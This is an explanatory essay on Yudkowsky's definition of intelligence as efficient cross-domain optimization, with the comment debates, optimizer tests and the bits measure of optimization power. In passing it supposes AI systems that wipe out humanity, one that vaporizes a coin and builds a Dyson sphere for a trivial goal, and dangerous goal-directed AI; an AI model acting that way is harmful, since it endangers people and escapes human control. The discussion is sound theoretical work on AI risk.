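# Intelligence defined as the power to steer the future

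## Where the definition came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in a series of blog posts in 2008. By this definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can steer the future into outcomes that rank high in its own preferences and are rare among all possible outcomes. "Cross-domain" means that it can do this for many kinds of problem, and "efficient" means that it uses little time, material or computation. Consciousness, emotion and similarity to human thought play no part. Yudkowsky was writing about AI powerful enough to help or harm all of humanity. In *Optimization*, one of the 2008 posts, he argued that the ability to steer the future is what matters in such AI, because a machine that wiped out humanity would do the same harm whether or not it was "really" intelligent.

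Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped found in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2008 its main concern was how to build an AI that would be good for humanity. He called such an AI "Friendly", which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had used to mean benevolent. He wrote the posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts later moved to LessWrong, a site he founded in 2009.

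### Three examples

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that intelligence had any single essence to define. His book chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described the mind as a system of many specialised, interdependent parts arranged in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed AI's past failures largely on the search for one simple principle, which he called "physics envy". The chapter also argued that evolution has no foresight, so it builds a complex feature only if each step is immediately useful, whereas a human designer can change several parts together in preparation for something that comes later.

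In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, posted on 25 September 2008, Yudkowsky describes how he got from there to a general idea. After the 2002 draft went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI looked much like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for human engineers to build, because they would not understand it. He later thought this a poor excuse, and wrote that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

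A science-fiction story that he never finished changed his mind. In the story, a physical effect worked backwards through time to fix some outcome, C. Because C had to happen, the earlier event B that led to it had to happen too, and so did the still earlier A that led to B. The effect cut the possible futures down to a few, even though nobody in the story planned the chain of events and nothing evolved. A similar device, the wish-granting Outcome Pump, appears in another of his posts.

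When Yudkowsky had only two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that the first had foresight and the second didn't. The fictional effect involved neither foresight nor evolution, which led him to ask what all three had in common. He answered that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

One of the three examples is an imaginary device. It can show that the idea of narrowing the future contains no hidden reference to minds or evolution, but not that the idea is useful for describing real machines.

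Yudkowsky warned that he could no longer be sure of the order of events or the years, and one commenter recalled that most of the change had come about a year earlier than he said. But the idea was certainly in place by May 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what a Friendly AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) said he was still writing "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence" where "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

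The change also affected his view of safety. In 2001, by his own account, he had thought of Friendliness as a precaution. Now he pictured a machine that takes in information, uses a model to link possible actions to possible outcomes, and scores the outcomes. With different scores, the same machine would steer toward different outcomes. He concluded that a design of his own from 1997 would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into general-purpose tools that had no use.

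The later idea is about what intelligence does, and the machinery that does it could still be as complicated as he had said. So he had not quite given in to the physics envy he complained of in 2002.

### Why not "achieving goals"?

Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as solving problems or achieving goals. Yudkowsky thought that this looks the same as squeezing the future only in hindsight. He objected to what the word "goal" brings to mind, since electrons have no goals and a person who imagines a goal also imagines somebody who wants it.

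Defining intelligence as achieving goals leads people to talk about the wisdom needed to choose between goals, or about an AI that realises its goals are not what its programmers meant. These ideas make sense for a person but not for a physical effect that determines outcomes, because the effect contains nobody who could be wise or have second thoughts. Yudkowsky wanted readers to start from the physical effect and add human traits only where they had a reason to.

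Measuring how far a process has narrowed the future still requires a ranking of outcomes, to determine which ones count as at least as good as the one it reached. Yudkowsky accepted this. In *Optimization*, he proposed that calling something an optimization process is useful if an observer can predict its results more easily from its goals than from a detailed account of its inner workings. Goals therefore remain as a tool for prediction, but the definition doesn't require desire, because an observer can infer a ranking from what a process keeps producing without assuming that anything feels a desire.

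Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, challenged this point, saying that his own mind was not an optimization process of the kind described. He gave the example of a toy agent that switches forever between two states, A and B. Neither a preference for A nor a preference for B explains its behaviour. Another commenter, Shane, answered that one could score whole histories and give the top score to endless switching. Roko replied that on those terms every agent trivially maximizes something. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not regard humans as consistent maximizers and that not everything in a mind is optimization, but that the insight stood. Roko still had a good point, because we learn nothing about a thing from a ranking made up afterwards to fit whatever it did.

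### Four terms

A commuter's journey home from work illustrates the vocabulary. She checks the departures, changes lines when a train doesn't come, and walks the last stretch if she has to.

All this together is an optimization process, which is any process, with or without a mind, that pushes the future into a narrow set of outcomes. Her preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better. Being stranded in town comes last, getting home by eight is better, and getting home by seven is better still. She doesn't need to have thought the ranking through, since someone who watched her for a month could write it down. Her target is the set of outcomes she steers toward, here getting home by eight or sooner.

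A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. As Yudkowsky noted in *Optimization*, the numbers become necessary when chance is involved. Suppose a traveler assigns 0 to being stranded, 8 to getting home by eight and 10 to getting home by seven. A fast connection gets her home by seven half the time and strands her the other half, so it is worth 5 on average. A slow train always gets her home by eight, so she takes the slow train. If getting home by eight scored only 4, the fast connection would be the better choice, although she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order.

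The ranking must not be circular. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology, where one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A population that keeps cycling through these variants makes no overall progress, so he would not call it optimizing.

He wrote "process" rather than "optimizer" because an outcome can depend on more than the agent pursuing it. A train commuter relies on tracks and a timetable that other people made. In a comment, Yudkowsky gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science to produce, as well as the crew that builds it. "Process" also covers natural selection, which nobody carries out.

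### The posts of 2008

Yudkowsky put the definition together between June and October. He began with *Optimization and the Singularity*, which *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization and the Singularity*, a notice from a later group rereading of his posts, dates to 23 June. The singularity here is the point at which machines become able to improve their own intelligence. Yudkowsky presented natural selection and human intelligence as two cases of optimization. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would break with all earlier history, in which evolution and human brains had improved their products but hardly changed themselves.

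*Optimization*, published in September, contained the ranking, a way to measure power by how improbable it would be to do equally well at random, and the claim that intelligence is optimization relative to the resources used. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, published on 25 September, gave the history.

In late October Yudkowsky wrote almost daily on the subject. *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October), *Belief in Intelligence* (25 October) and *Aiming at the Target* (26 October) discuss how one can be confident that a stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the moves. *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October) explains how to measure optimization in bits, with each halving of the possibilities counting as one bit. The full phrase is the title of the 28 October post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*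 credits that post with dividing power by resources, but Yudkowsky had already proposed this in September. The new step was to make breadth part of the definition, so a system that excels at one game but can do nothing else does not meet it.

Hanson immediately objected to the division by resources. Yudkowsky answered on 29 October in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, asking whether economists had a better measure. On 30 October, in *Intelligence in Economics*, he asked what use economists might have for a general notion of intelligence. The two had a longer debate about AI that winter, which they and colleagues later turned into a book.

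In the 29 October post, Yudkowsky also listed what he wanted from a definition. It should separate what a thing does from what it looks like. He thought the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human, fails this requirement. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this does not help anyone build an aeroplane. A definition should not be tied to humans, a problem he illustrated by imagining the Wright brothers working with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. It should leave room for shortcuts, such as winning at chess by taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand. It should also allow comparisons between systems that want different things. Average utility cannot do this, because adding 3 to every score or multiplying every score by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged.

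He gave up the requirement that a practical test yield the quantity he defined, which is a serious loss. He admitted that nobody can compute optimization power exactly for any real-world problem, and he compared it to ideal probabilistic reasoning, which people can only approximate.

### Beside seventy-one others

The 2008 posts drew on earlier work. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Yudkowsky dismissed the first two groups as "black boxes containing human parts", meaning that they explain intelligence in terms of reasoning, understanding and other human abilities that themselves need explaining.

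This criticism is fair for much of the list but too harsh for some entries. The psychologist J. P. Das defined intelligence as the ability to plan and structure one's behaviour "with an end in view", which is close to steering toward a target. Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, within one's own society.

Yudkowsky found definitions closer to his own among AI researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, which covers efficiency but does not mention breadth. Legg and Hutter's own definition covers breadth but leaves out the resources used: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had also turned it into a formula. Their definition concerns an individual agent that interacts with an environment,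 so it does not obviously fit natural selection, one of the three cases from which Yudkowsky started.

Yudkowsky singled out the definition by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two AI researchers of an earlier generation. They defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers beforehand like "an immense search space". Yudkowsky thought this was about as close as one could get to his own notion without measuring in bits. Their definition includes speed and a small target in a large space, but it does not require success across many kinds of problem. It also leaves open who decides what is adequate, which Yudkowsky settles by the system's own preferences.

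At least one AI researcher on the list, Hideyuki Nakashima, would not have accepted that settlement. He defined intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment, and added that the criteria for "properly" do not exist beforehand and that the system acquires them as it goes along. Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of outcomes before it can give a result, so it is of little use for a system that is still working out what counts as success.

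## A chess champion and a thermostat: which systems count as optimizers

In *Belief in Intelligence* (October 2008), Yudkowsky asked what he was predicting when he believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, was a highly intelligent player. He was too weak a player to foresee Kasparov's moves, so in any position he could only guess the best move he could find himself. But he would guess the same move for "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster well below world-championship level. If his guesses for the two men never differed, it is hard to see what he meant by calling Kasparov the better player.

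His answer was that the belief is about how the game ends. Every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win. A vast number of final positions are wins for Kasparov, but the prediction still has content because a vast number of others would prove it wrong.

He gave a second example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He can predict this without a map or even knowing where they started, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

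Most predictions work forward from the present, as when someone computes the paths of the planets step by step. Shortcuts exist, but they usually cover the steps in between as well. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, the same rule gives heads after a hundred minutes and tails after 37. But Yudkowsky can use what he knows about his friend to predict only the destination, not the turns.

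In his post the next day, he pictured all possible outcomes inside a circle, with those an agent prefers nearer the centre. The more intelligent he thinks the agent is, the closer to the centre he expects the result to fall. If a powerful enemy forces a bad outcome, he still expects a more intelligent agent to lose less badly. He added that a driver on the way to the supermarket is really aiming at futures in which she doesn't starve, since she would stay at home if she knew the shelves were empty. So someone who knows her target can also predict what she would do if circumstances changed.

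### Two tests

We already know that friends and chess players want things, but with an unfamiliar system, an observer first has to decide whether to think in terms of wants at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes two tests for when to take this stance.

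The compression test counts a system as an optimizer only if stating its goal and how powerful it is shortens the description of what it does. Suppose somebody flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. Claiming that a mind wanted exactly that string doesn't shorten the description, because stating the goal means writing out all 30 results. Yudkowsky took the idea from minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor, which favours the explanation that takes the least space to write down together with the data.

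Kasparov easily counts as an optimizer if there are many games to describe. The short sentence "He plays to win, and he is much stronger than his opponents" accounts for most of the results in a long career, but it barely shortens the description of one game. In a comment, Yudkowsky agreed that for a single problem, "This is the goal" may be hardly shorter than "This is the output".

An observer who doesn't know a system's preferences has to infer them. The observer uses some of the evidence to show that an optimizer exists, some to work out its target and some to estimate its power. Only the remaining observations that the inferred target explains or predicts can justify the assumption that the system is an optimizer. Yudkowsky compared this to a business whose revenue has to exceed its costs.

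To pass the simpler-rule test, a system must have no equally good description that leaves out wants. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads. "The coin wants to land heads" covers a million flips in a few words, so the coin passes the compression test. But "the coin always lands heads" is just as good, so the coin fails the simpler-rule test. Yudkowsky concluded that it makes sense to talk of optimization when people can disturb a system too much to predict its steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

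As Dennett pointed out, whether the intentional stance is useful depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a mechanism and wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict people. By these tests, Kasparov would be an optimizer for us but not for that mind. This is harmless if the tests only show when a way of talking is useful. But it fits badly with Yudkowsky's claim that the power to steer the future is what matters in advanced AI, because the harm a machine does is the same whoever is watching. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power in bits does better because it doesn't mention the observer's skill at prediction.

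### The pinball and the thermostat

A commenter called Nominull objected to the chess example. He pointed out that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball as it bounces off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole, and he asked whether gravity was "really such a genius."

One reader replied that people do predict the ball step by step, but too quickly to notice. The ball moves down from almost any point, then down again from the next, until it can go no lower. If someone raises the hole or blocks it, the same reasoning leads to a different resting place.

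Another reader imagined a simplified machine in which a ball falls through tubes and goes left or right at random at each fork. Anyone who knows the odds at each fork can prove that the ball reaches the bottom. The reader argued that the odds on each move are not enough to predict that Kasparov will win, and that one also has to know he is trying to win. That is true if the odds come from a weak player. Exact odds for every move by either player, in every possible position, would determine how often Kasparov wins, but nobody has them.

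A third reply was that gravity never lets water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A chess player does something like this when she gives up a piece to win the game, whereas a pinball that lodges behind a faulty bumper stays there. The difference is real, but it can't be what distinguishes optimizers, because natural selection has no foresight either and Yudkowsky counts it as an optimization process.

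The thermostat is harder to classify. A commenter addressed as Richard said that Yudkowsky was describing an ordinary feature of control systems. If Richard sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people and machines are warming the room. He can say only that the heating will run more at night than by day, and less when many people visit with computers.

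Richard thought the chess player and the driver are unpredictable for the same reason. Circumstances vary, and at each moment the system does whatever brings the result closer. We know exactly how a thermostat does this, nearly know how a driver does it, and know almost nothing about how Kasparov does it. Richard attributed the difference to our ignorance and saw nothing mysterious about Kasparov.

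Another commenter told Richard that he was making Yudkowsky's own point. But Richard also said that a thermostat doesn't optimize anything. If he was right, a predictable result reached by unpredictable steps is not enough to identify an optimizer.

Yudkowsky's tests separate the thermostat from the chess player, though only for an informed observer. "It keeps the room at 20°C" summarises months of temperature readings, so the thermostat passes the compression test. But anyone who knows how it works can say that it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. This rule is about as short and, given the weather, also predicts when the heating switches. A visitor who had never seen a thermostat, and noticed only that the room returned to 20°C whenever somebody opened a window, would find it useful to think in terms of a target.

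A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action was infinitely intelligent. Under this principle, bodies move along paths for which a quantity called the action is, in the simplest cases, as small as possible, and the commenter could never find paths as good as the ones that planets and stars follow. The simpler-rule test also resolves this case, because Newton's laws give the same paths moment by moment without using a target.

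### A target for every behaviour

One commenter asked for an example of something that is *not* an optimization in Yudkowsky's sense. Another answered that this was like asking for something without a weight. A randomly chosen thing will almost never score exactly zero at promoting a randomly chosen goal, and to optimize nothing, it would have to score exactly zero for every possible goal.

Roko had run into the same difficulty in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. His toy agent was a tiny program that switches forever between two states, A and B. He contrasted it with a program that outputs A and stops, which he accepted as a maximizer that scores A at 1 and B at 0.

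A commenter defended the view that the alternating program also maximizes something by writing a scoring function. It divides the history into pairs of steps and gives two points for each "B, A", one point for a pair that is half right, and none otherwise. An alternation that begins with B gets the highest possible score, but one that begins with A, as Roko's does, gets zero. Swapping the two letters would fix the function, but only by fitting it to the sequence it is supposed to explain.

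Roko then limited his objection to functions that score the state of the world at a single moment. A commenter named Carl replied that standard theories score whole histories because some things people value, such as pleasure, take time and can't be judged from a single moment.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah generalized the argument in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action for every possible history, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour scores less, so the policy maximizes U.

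A reader who had co-written an earlier paper with the same idea noticed that, under this construction, an agent might take one wrong action if doing so kept it running longer and let it collect more points. To fix this, the agent should get 0 at every step after it deviates. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been assuming a process that never ends.

He was criticizing an argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments show that an agent whose choices don't fit one consistent set of preferences could do better by its own standards. People are unlikely to spot such mistakes in a mind much smarter than theirs, so it should look to them as if it maximizes expected utility. Many people then conclude that it will pursue goals, with the dangers that brings.

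Shah accepted that such a mind would look like a maximizer, but he denied that it must therefore pursue goals. A robot that twitches at random also maximizes some utility function, but we wouldn't say it has a goal. He thought an agent could in principle know how to bring about different outcomes and never act on that knowledge. He left open whether people would build goal-directed AI for other reasons.

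The compression test is a good reason to reject Shah's construction as an explanation. His function lists the right action for every history, so it is as long as the policy itself. Roko's program fails the simpler-rule test because "A, then B, then repeat" is as short as "It wants to alternate" and also specifies which comes first. Neither example gives us a reason to call the system an optimizer.

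A drawback of this answer is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest description differs by at most a fixed amount. That difference hardly matters for a long record of behaviour, but for a short one it could decide whether a system counts as an optimizer.

Shah also expected a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it to pursue goals most of the time. His reason was that such a function has to be relatively simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

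*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply from 2019, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace went further in 2021, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that behaviour isn't coherent merely because an observer can rationalize it that way. For example, a woman might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry and a third to get her apple back. An observer could say that she enjoys swapping, but if she only wanted fruit, she has wasted three pennies. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so on Grace's view something other than her behaviour must determine what she wants.

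### Returning to the target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without mentioning wants or observers. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from any point in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while it is running, the program continues from the new number and reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Another example is a team building a house in a sealed chamber. If someone gets in and knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

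Flint treats the builders, bricks and building site as one system and doesn't ask which part is doing the optimizing. He also judges the system by how well it recovers from disturbances, rather than by how improbable the result is, as Yudkowsky does. The bottle cap, a puzzle from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, illustrates the difference. A cap keeps water in a bottle when it could otherwise be in many more places, so the result looks improbable. But a water molecule moved outside doesn't go back, so Flint concludes that a capped bottle is not an optimizing system.

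The table applies both approaches to the cases above, most of which Flint did not discuss.

| Case | Yudkowsky's two tests | Flint's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov against Mr. G | Yes, given enough games | Yes. He adjusts to whatever Mr. G plays and still reaches a win. |
| The drive to the airport | Yes | Yes. The friend finds another route if a road is closed. |
| The coin that always lands heads | No. "Always heads" is enough. | Weakly, if the coin is weighted. No, if both sides are heads, because there is no other result to move away from. |
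| The pinball | No. The odds at each bounce are enough. | Weakly, until something blocks the hole. |
| The thermostat | No, for anyone who knows its rule | Yes, as long as the heating can cope. |
| The program that alternates between A and B | No. Its own code is a better description. | No. It keeps visiting both states, so the target is no smaller than the set of starting points. |

The approaches disagree about whether the pinball and the thermostat are optimizers. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, so he can count both without treating them as equal to Kasparov. He compares a ball rolling into a valley alone with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier on the slope stops the first ball, but the robot can lift the second one over. The system with the robot recovers from many more kinds of disturbance. It is also easier to break, since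 a tiny change to the robot's memory can disable it.

A different tiny change could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this property retargetability. A microscopic change can't send the lone ball somewhere else. The thermostat is more like the robot than the pinball in this respect, because turning a dial gives it a new target, just as a word to the driver would change the destination. Retargetability therefore separates the thermostat from the pinball without relying on what an observer knows.

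Flint's definition leaves open how small the target set has to be. Yudkowsky's readers had already argued about this in 2008, when one claimed that nature is an optimizer because it maximizes entropy, or disorder. Another replied that disorder is an enormous target, since nearly all possible arrangements are disordered. Flint similarly thought the universe as a whole was at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

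His essay is less consistent about satellites. He first says, correctly, that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. But he later uses a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop within its target set.

A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the definition is not especially new, since mathematicians who study changing systems have long called such a target set an attractor. The part about disturbances adds nothing either, because a system that heads for the target from everywhere in the basin will still do so after any push that leaves it in the basin. *Defining optimization*, an essay on the same problem, describes attractors as "boring optimization". They fit most definitions, but people usually care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive, which a ball rolling downhill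 is not.

The reviewer's main complaint was that Flint left out learning. The reviewer took Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" to mean that an agent can steer toward its goal in many worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, a spreading infection and runaway global warming are optimizing systems just as much as a dangerous AI is, although people would have to deal with each very differently.

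## A car and a string of ten million bits: how optimization power is counted

In *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky explains how to work out the number of bits that an outcome is worth.

### The procedure

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure, which is the rule that says how much of the space of possible outcomes each outcome takes up. If the outcomes are separate and finite in number, the simplest measure counts each of them once. The steps are:

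1. Find the total size of the space of possible outcomes.
2. Take the outcome that the process reached, and add up the sizes of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including that one.
3. Divide this sum by the total. The resulting fraction is the probability that a random draw would do as well or better.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the fraction and reverse its sign. This gives the number of halvings, or bits.

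If m is the measure and x is the outcome reached, the formula is:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ m(outcomes ranked at least as high as x) ÷ m(all outcomes) ]

Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Only one of the two outcomes is at least as good as "saved", so the fraction is 1/2 and setting the switch correctly takes 1 bit. If a dial has eight positions and someone reaches the second best, the fraction is 2/8, which is 2 bits. An outcome that only one in a million random tries would match takes 19.9 bits. People usually round this to 20, since 20 halvings pick out one in 1,048,576.

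Yudkowsky uses the Toyota Corolla as an example of something whose optimization power is too large to calculate. A Corolla has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. He wrote that someone who tried one random arrangement of them in every Planck interval, an unimaginably short unit of time, would wait many ages of the universe for anything as good as a wheeled wagon. Even among arrangements that are recognisably cars, most are worse than the Corolla. Mixing up the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always break it. A tiny fraction of designs are faster, safer or cheaper to run, so the Corolla is optimized without being the best possible car.

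Hardly anyone values a Corolla for its own sake, so this ranking is of means, ordered by how well they serve what people want. Yudkowsky thought that ranking means could reveal optimization even when nobody knows the final goal. If explorers found alien machinery wired with flexible superconducting cables, they could see that the cables carried electricity extremely well without knowing what the electricity was for.

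He also answered a worry that this is the creationists' argument, in which a rabbit is too improbable to have come from shaking a box of atoms. A random draw would almost never produce a rabbit, but natural selection doesn't draw at random. It keeps the chance changes that work and builds on them.

An AI can have a large effect on the world while scoring very few bits. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. It can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to keep checking that the coin is gone. Yudkowsky had written that an AI with a weak ability to steer the future toward its preferences could neither help nor harm humanity much. The coin AI is a counterexample if "ability" means the bits it scores on its own goal. Yudkowsky's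 claim is more plausible if the word means what the AI could score across many possible goals, since anything that can build a Dyson sphere could bring about outcomes much less likely than a coin not landing heads.

### Why a forced switch gives off heat

Yudkowsky connected his measure to entropy. A system's entropy, in bits, is the amount of information someone would need to find out exactly which state it is in. A switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy, and forcing it to 1 removes that bit.

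The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the bit has to go somewhere else. This is because the basic laws of physics never turn two different starting states into the same final state. If the switch ends up the same whether it began at 0 or 1, the surroundings must end up different. In Yudkowsky's example, a single photon of waste heat carries the difference into space.

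People care about the switch but not the photon, so entropy "relative to a preference ordering", as Yudkowsky called it, has fallen even though physical entropy hasn't. He thought living things mostly do this, putting the variables they care about in order and pushing the disorder into variables that don't matter to them. A creature that cared as much about every photon as about the switch could never reduce entropy in this sense.

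A commenter asked how the formula could be a measure of entropy. If N outcomes are equally likely, identifying the actual one takes log₂ N bits. After learning only that the outcome is one of the k at least as good as some result, identifying it takes log₂ k bits. The difference, log₂ (N/k), is the optimization power. For the second-best position on the eight-position dial, uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the power is 2 bits.

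Another commenter wondered whether a different mind might see only the photon and conclude that a "photon maximiser" had hit the switch by accident. The formula scores the same event separately for each ranking, so an observer must choose a ranking before measuring how much optimization took place. The evidence for that choice comes from predicting what the process does, as the compression test requires.

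### Ten million bits

In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader called Toby complained that Yudkowsky had given no precise examples, and offered two problems that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the string has to sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file.

There are 2^10,000,000 possible strings of ten million bits. Only two of them, all 0s and all 1s, have no neighbouring bits that differ. That is a fraction of 2/2^10,000,000, so either string scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings encode nice songs, so a song scores lower. The gap may be small, because a million times as many solutions lowers the score by only 20 bits. But a few lines of code can print ten million 0s, whereas writing a song takes much more time, computation and skill. Toby thought that whatever produces the song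 shows more intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that the easy problem looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that prints the string and don't notice the mental work of inventing it. A mind too dim to think of the program might have to struggle over every bit, yet might find it easy to sing in MP3 format. If the only method were to submit random strings to a sealed box that returns yes or no, the string of identical bits would be harder to find than the song.

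Yudkowsky therefore wanted to define "impressiveness", the sense that a solution took effort to find, on top of optimization power. It needs extra facts about people, such as which solutions they find obvious. A solution that is obvious to a human may be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail. People also count effort differently depending on whether they consider the programmers or the program. For the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, all its good moves came from the single effort of writing the program, but the machine had to search for moves afresh in every game. Yudkowsky thought this was partly why people kept saying that AI had made no progress. They started counting from what a human does without effort, so a machine that couldn't do even the obvious things seemed worse than unintelligent.

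The sealed box matters to his reply, as another commenter noticed. Suppose the box instead reports how many neighbouring pairs match. Flipping every bit from some point to the end of the string changes only the pair at that point, so a searcher can fix the pairs one at a time. This takes at most 9,999,999 tests, whereas random guessing with a yes-or-no box would take about 2^9,999,999 on average. The target is equally small in both cases, but the search is far easier when the box reports the count. Toby's problem is easy because it has structure that a searcher can use, and the formula ignores such structure.

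*How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, has an example of the same difficulty that doesn't depend on what humans find obvious. One task is to find a number y that gives a required total when added to a known number x. Another is to find true and false values that make a logical formula come out as required. The first takes one subtraction. Nobody knows a method for the second that is fast on all large formulas, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Yet the two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and then a solver of either gets the same score. The commenter who proposed this example objected that, by this measure, a pocket calculator would be as powerful as a machine that could solve a huge class of hard problems.

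Yudkowsky's reply shows that his measure is consistent, but also that it is quite limited, because it measures how rare a result is and not how hard it was to find. He had already said in the comments that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits scored in one domain. Optimization power measures how far an outcome has moved up a ranking, which is more useful to someone who cares about what happens to the world than to someone who wants to compare minds.

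### How large is the space?

The ranking of outcomes doesn't determine their sizes, so the measure has to come from somewhere else. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky how he would choose it, since real solutions are not separate, countable items.

With continuous quantities, the score can depend on which quantity we assume is evenly distributed. Suppose a workshop makes square tiles up to 2 metres wide, prefers small ones, and produces one that is 1 metre wide. If all widths are equally likely, half of the possible tiles are at least as small, so the score is 1 bit. If all areas up to 4 square metres are equally likely, only a quarter are, so the score is 2 bits.

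Another commenter complained that many search spaces have no natural limit. Someone who wants the shortest program that reproduces the human genome might search all programs under 1 gigabyte or all programs under 10 gigabytes. The commenter expected this choice to make no difference to the difficulty, but searching the larger space adds 72 billion bits to the score. The larger space contains about 2^72,000,000,000 times as many programs, while the programs at least as short as the one found are the same in both.

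One answer is to measure outcomes by how probable they would be without the optimizer. Yudkowsky suggested this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he described the measure as giving the "unoptimized probabilities". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), the power of a process is how unlikely its goals would be to come true without it. Adding outcomes that would never happen therefore doesn't change the result. If the world-saving switch already had a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being in the right position, making sure of it counts as about a thousandth of a bit. If the chance was 1 in 1,024, it counts as 10 bits.

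This version requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and there may be several to choose from. Without the friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport, the car never leaves the kerb, so the chance of arriving is almost zero and the score is enormous. Another baseline is a driver who turns at random. If there are 20 junctions with three exits each and only one route leads to the airport, the chance is one in about 3.5 billion, which gives 31.7 bits. Two drivers on the same journey will rank in the same order under either baseline. But a single driver's score means little without its baseline, and comparing a driver with, say, a chess player requires two baselines that are somehow equivalent.

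It also makes the measure a poor way to detect optimizers, because to work out what would happen without the optimizer, an observer must already know which part of the world it is.

### Exhaustive search

If the measure ignores the resources used, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. A commenter on *Optimization* made this point in the first discussion of the measure. Exhaustive search always reaches the top of the ranking, so no other method can score higher. Random guessing also scores well given enough draws. The best of a million draws scores about 20 bits, and each additional bit requires twice as many draws.

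In the long argument that followed the opening post of *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic said that a measure that gives full marks to a "brain-dead algorithm" does not measure power. The poster replied that the score depends on the outcome achieved, and that achieving an outcome takes time. If an AI will be destroyed within a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

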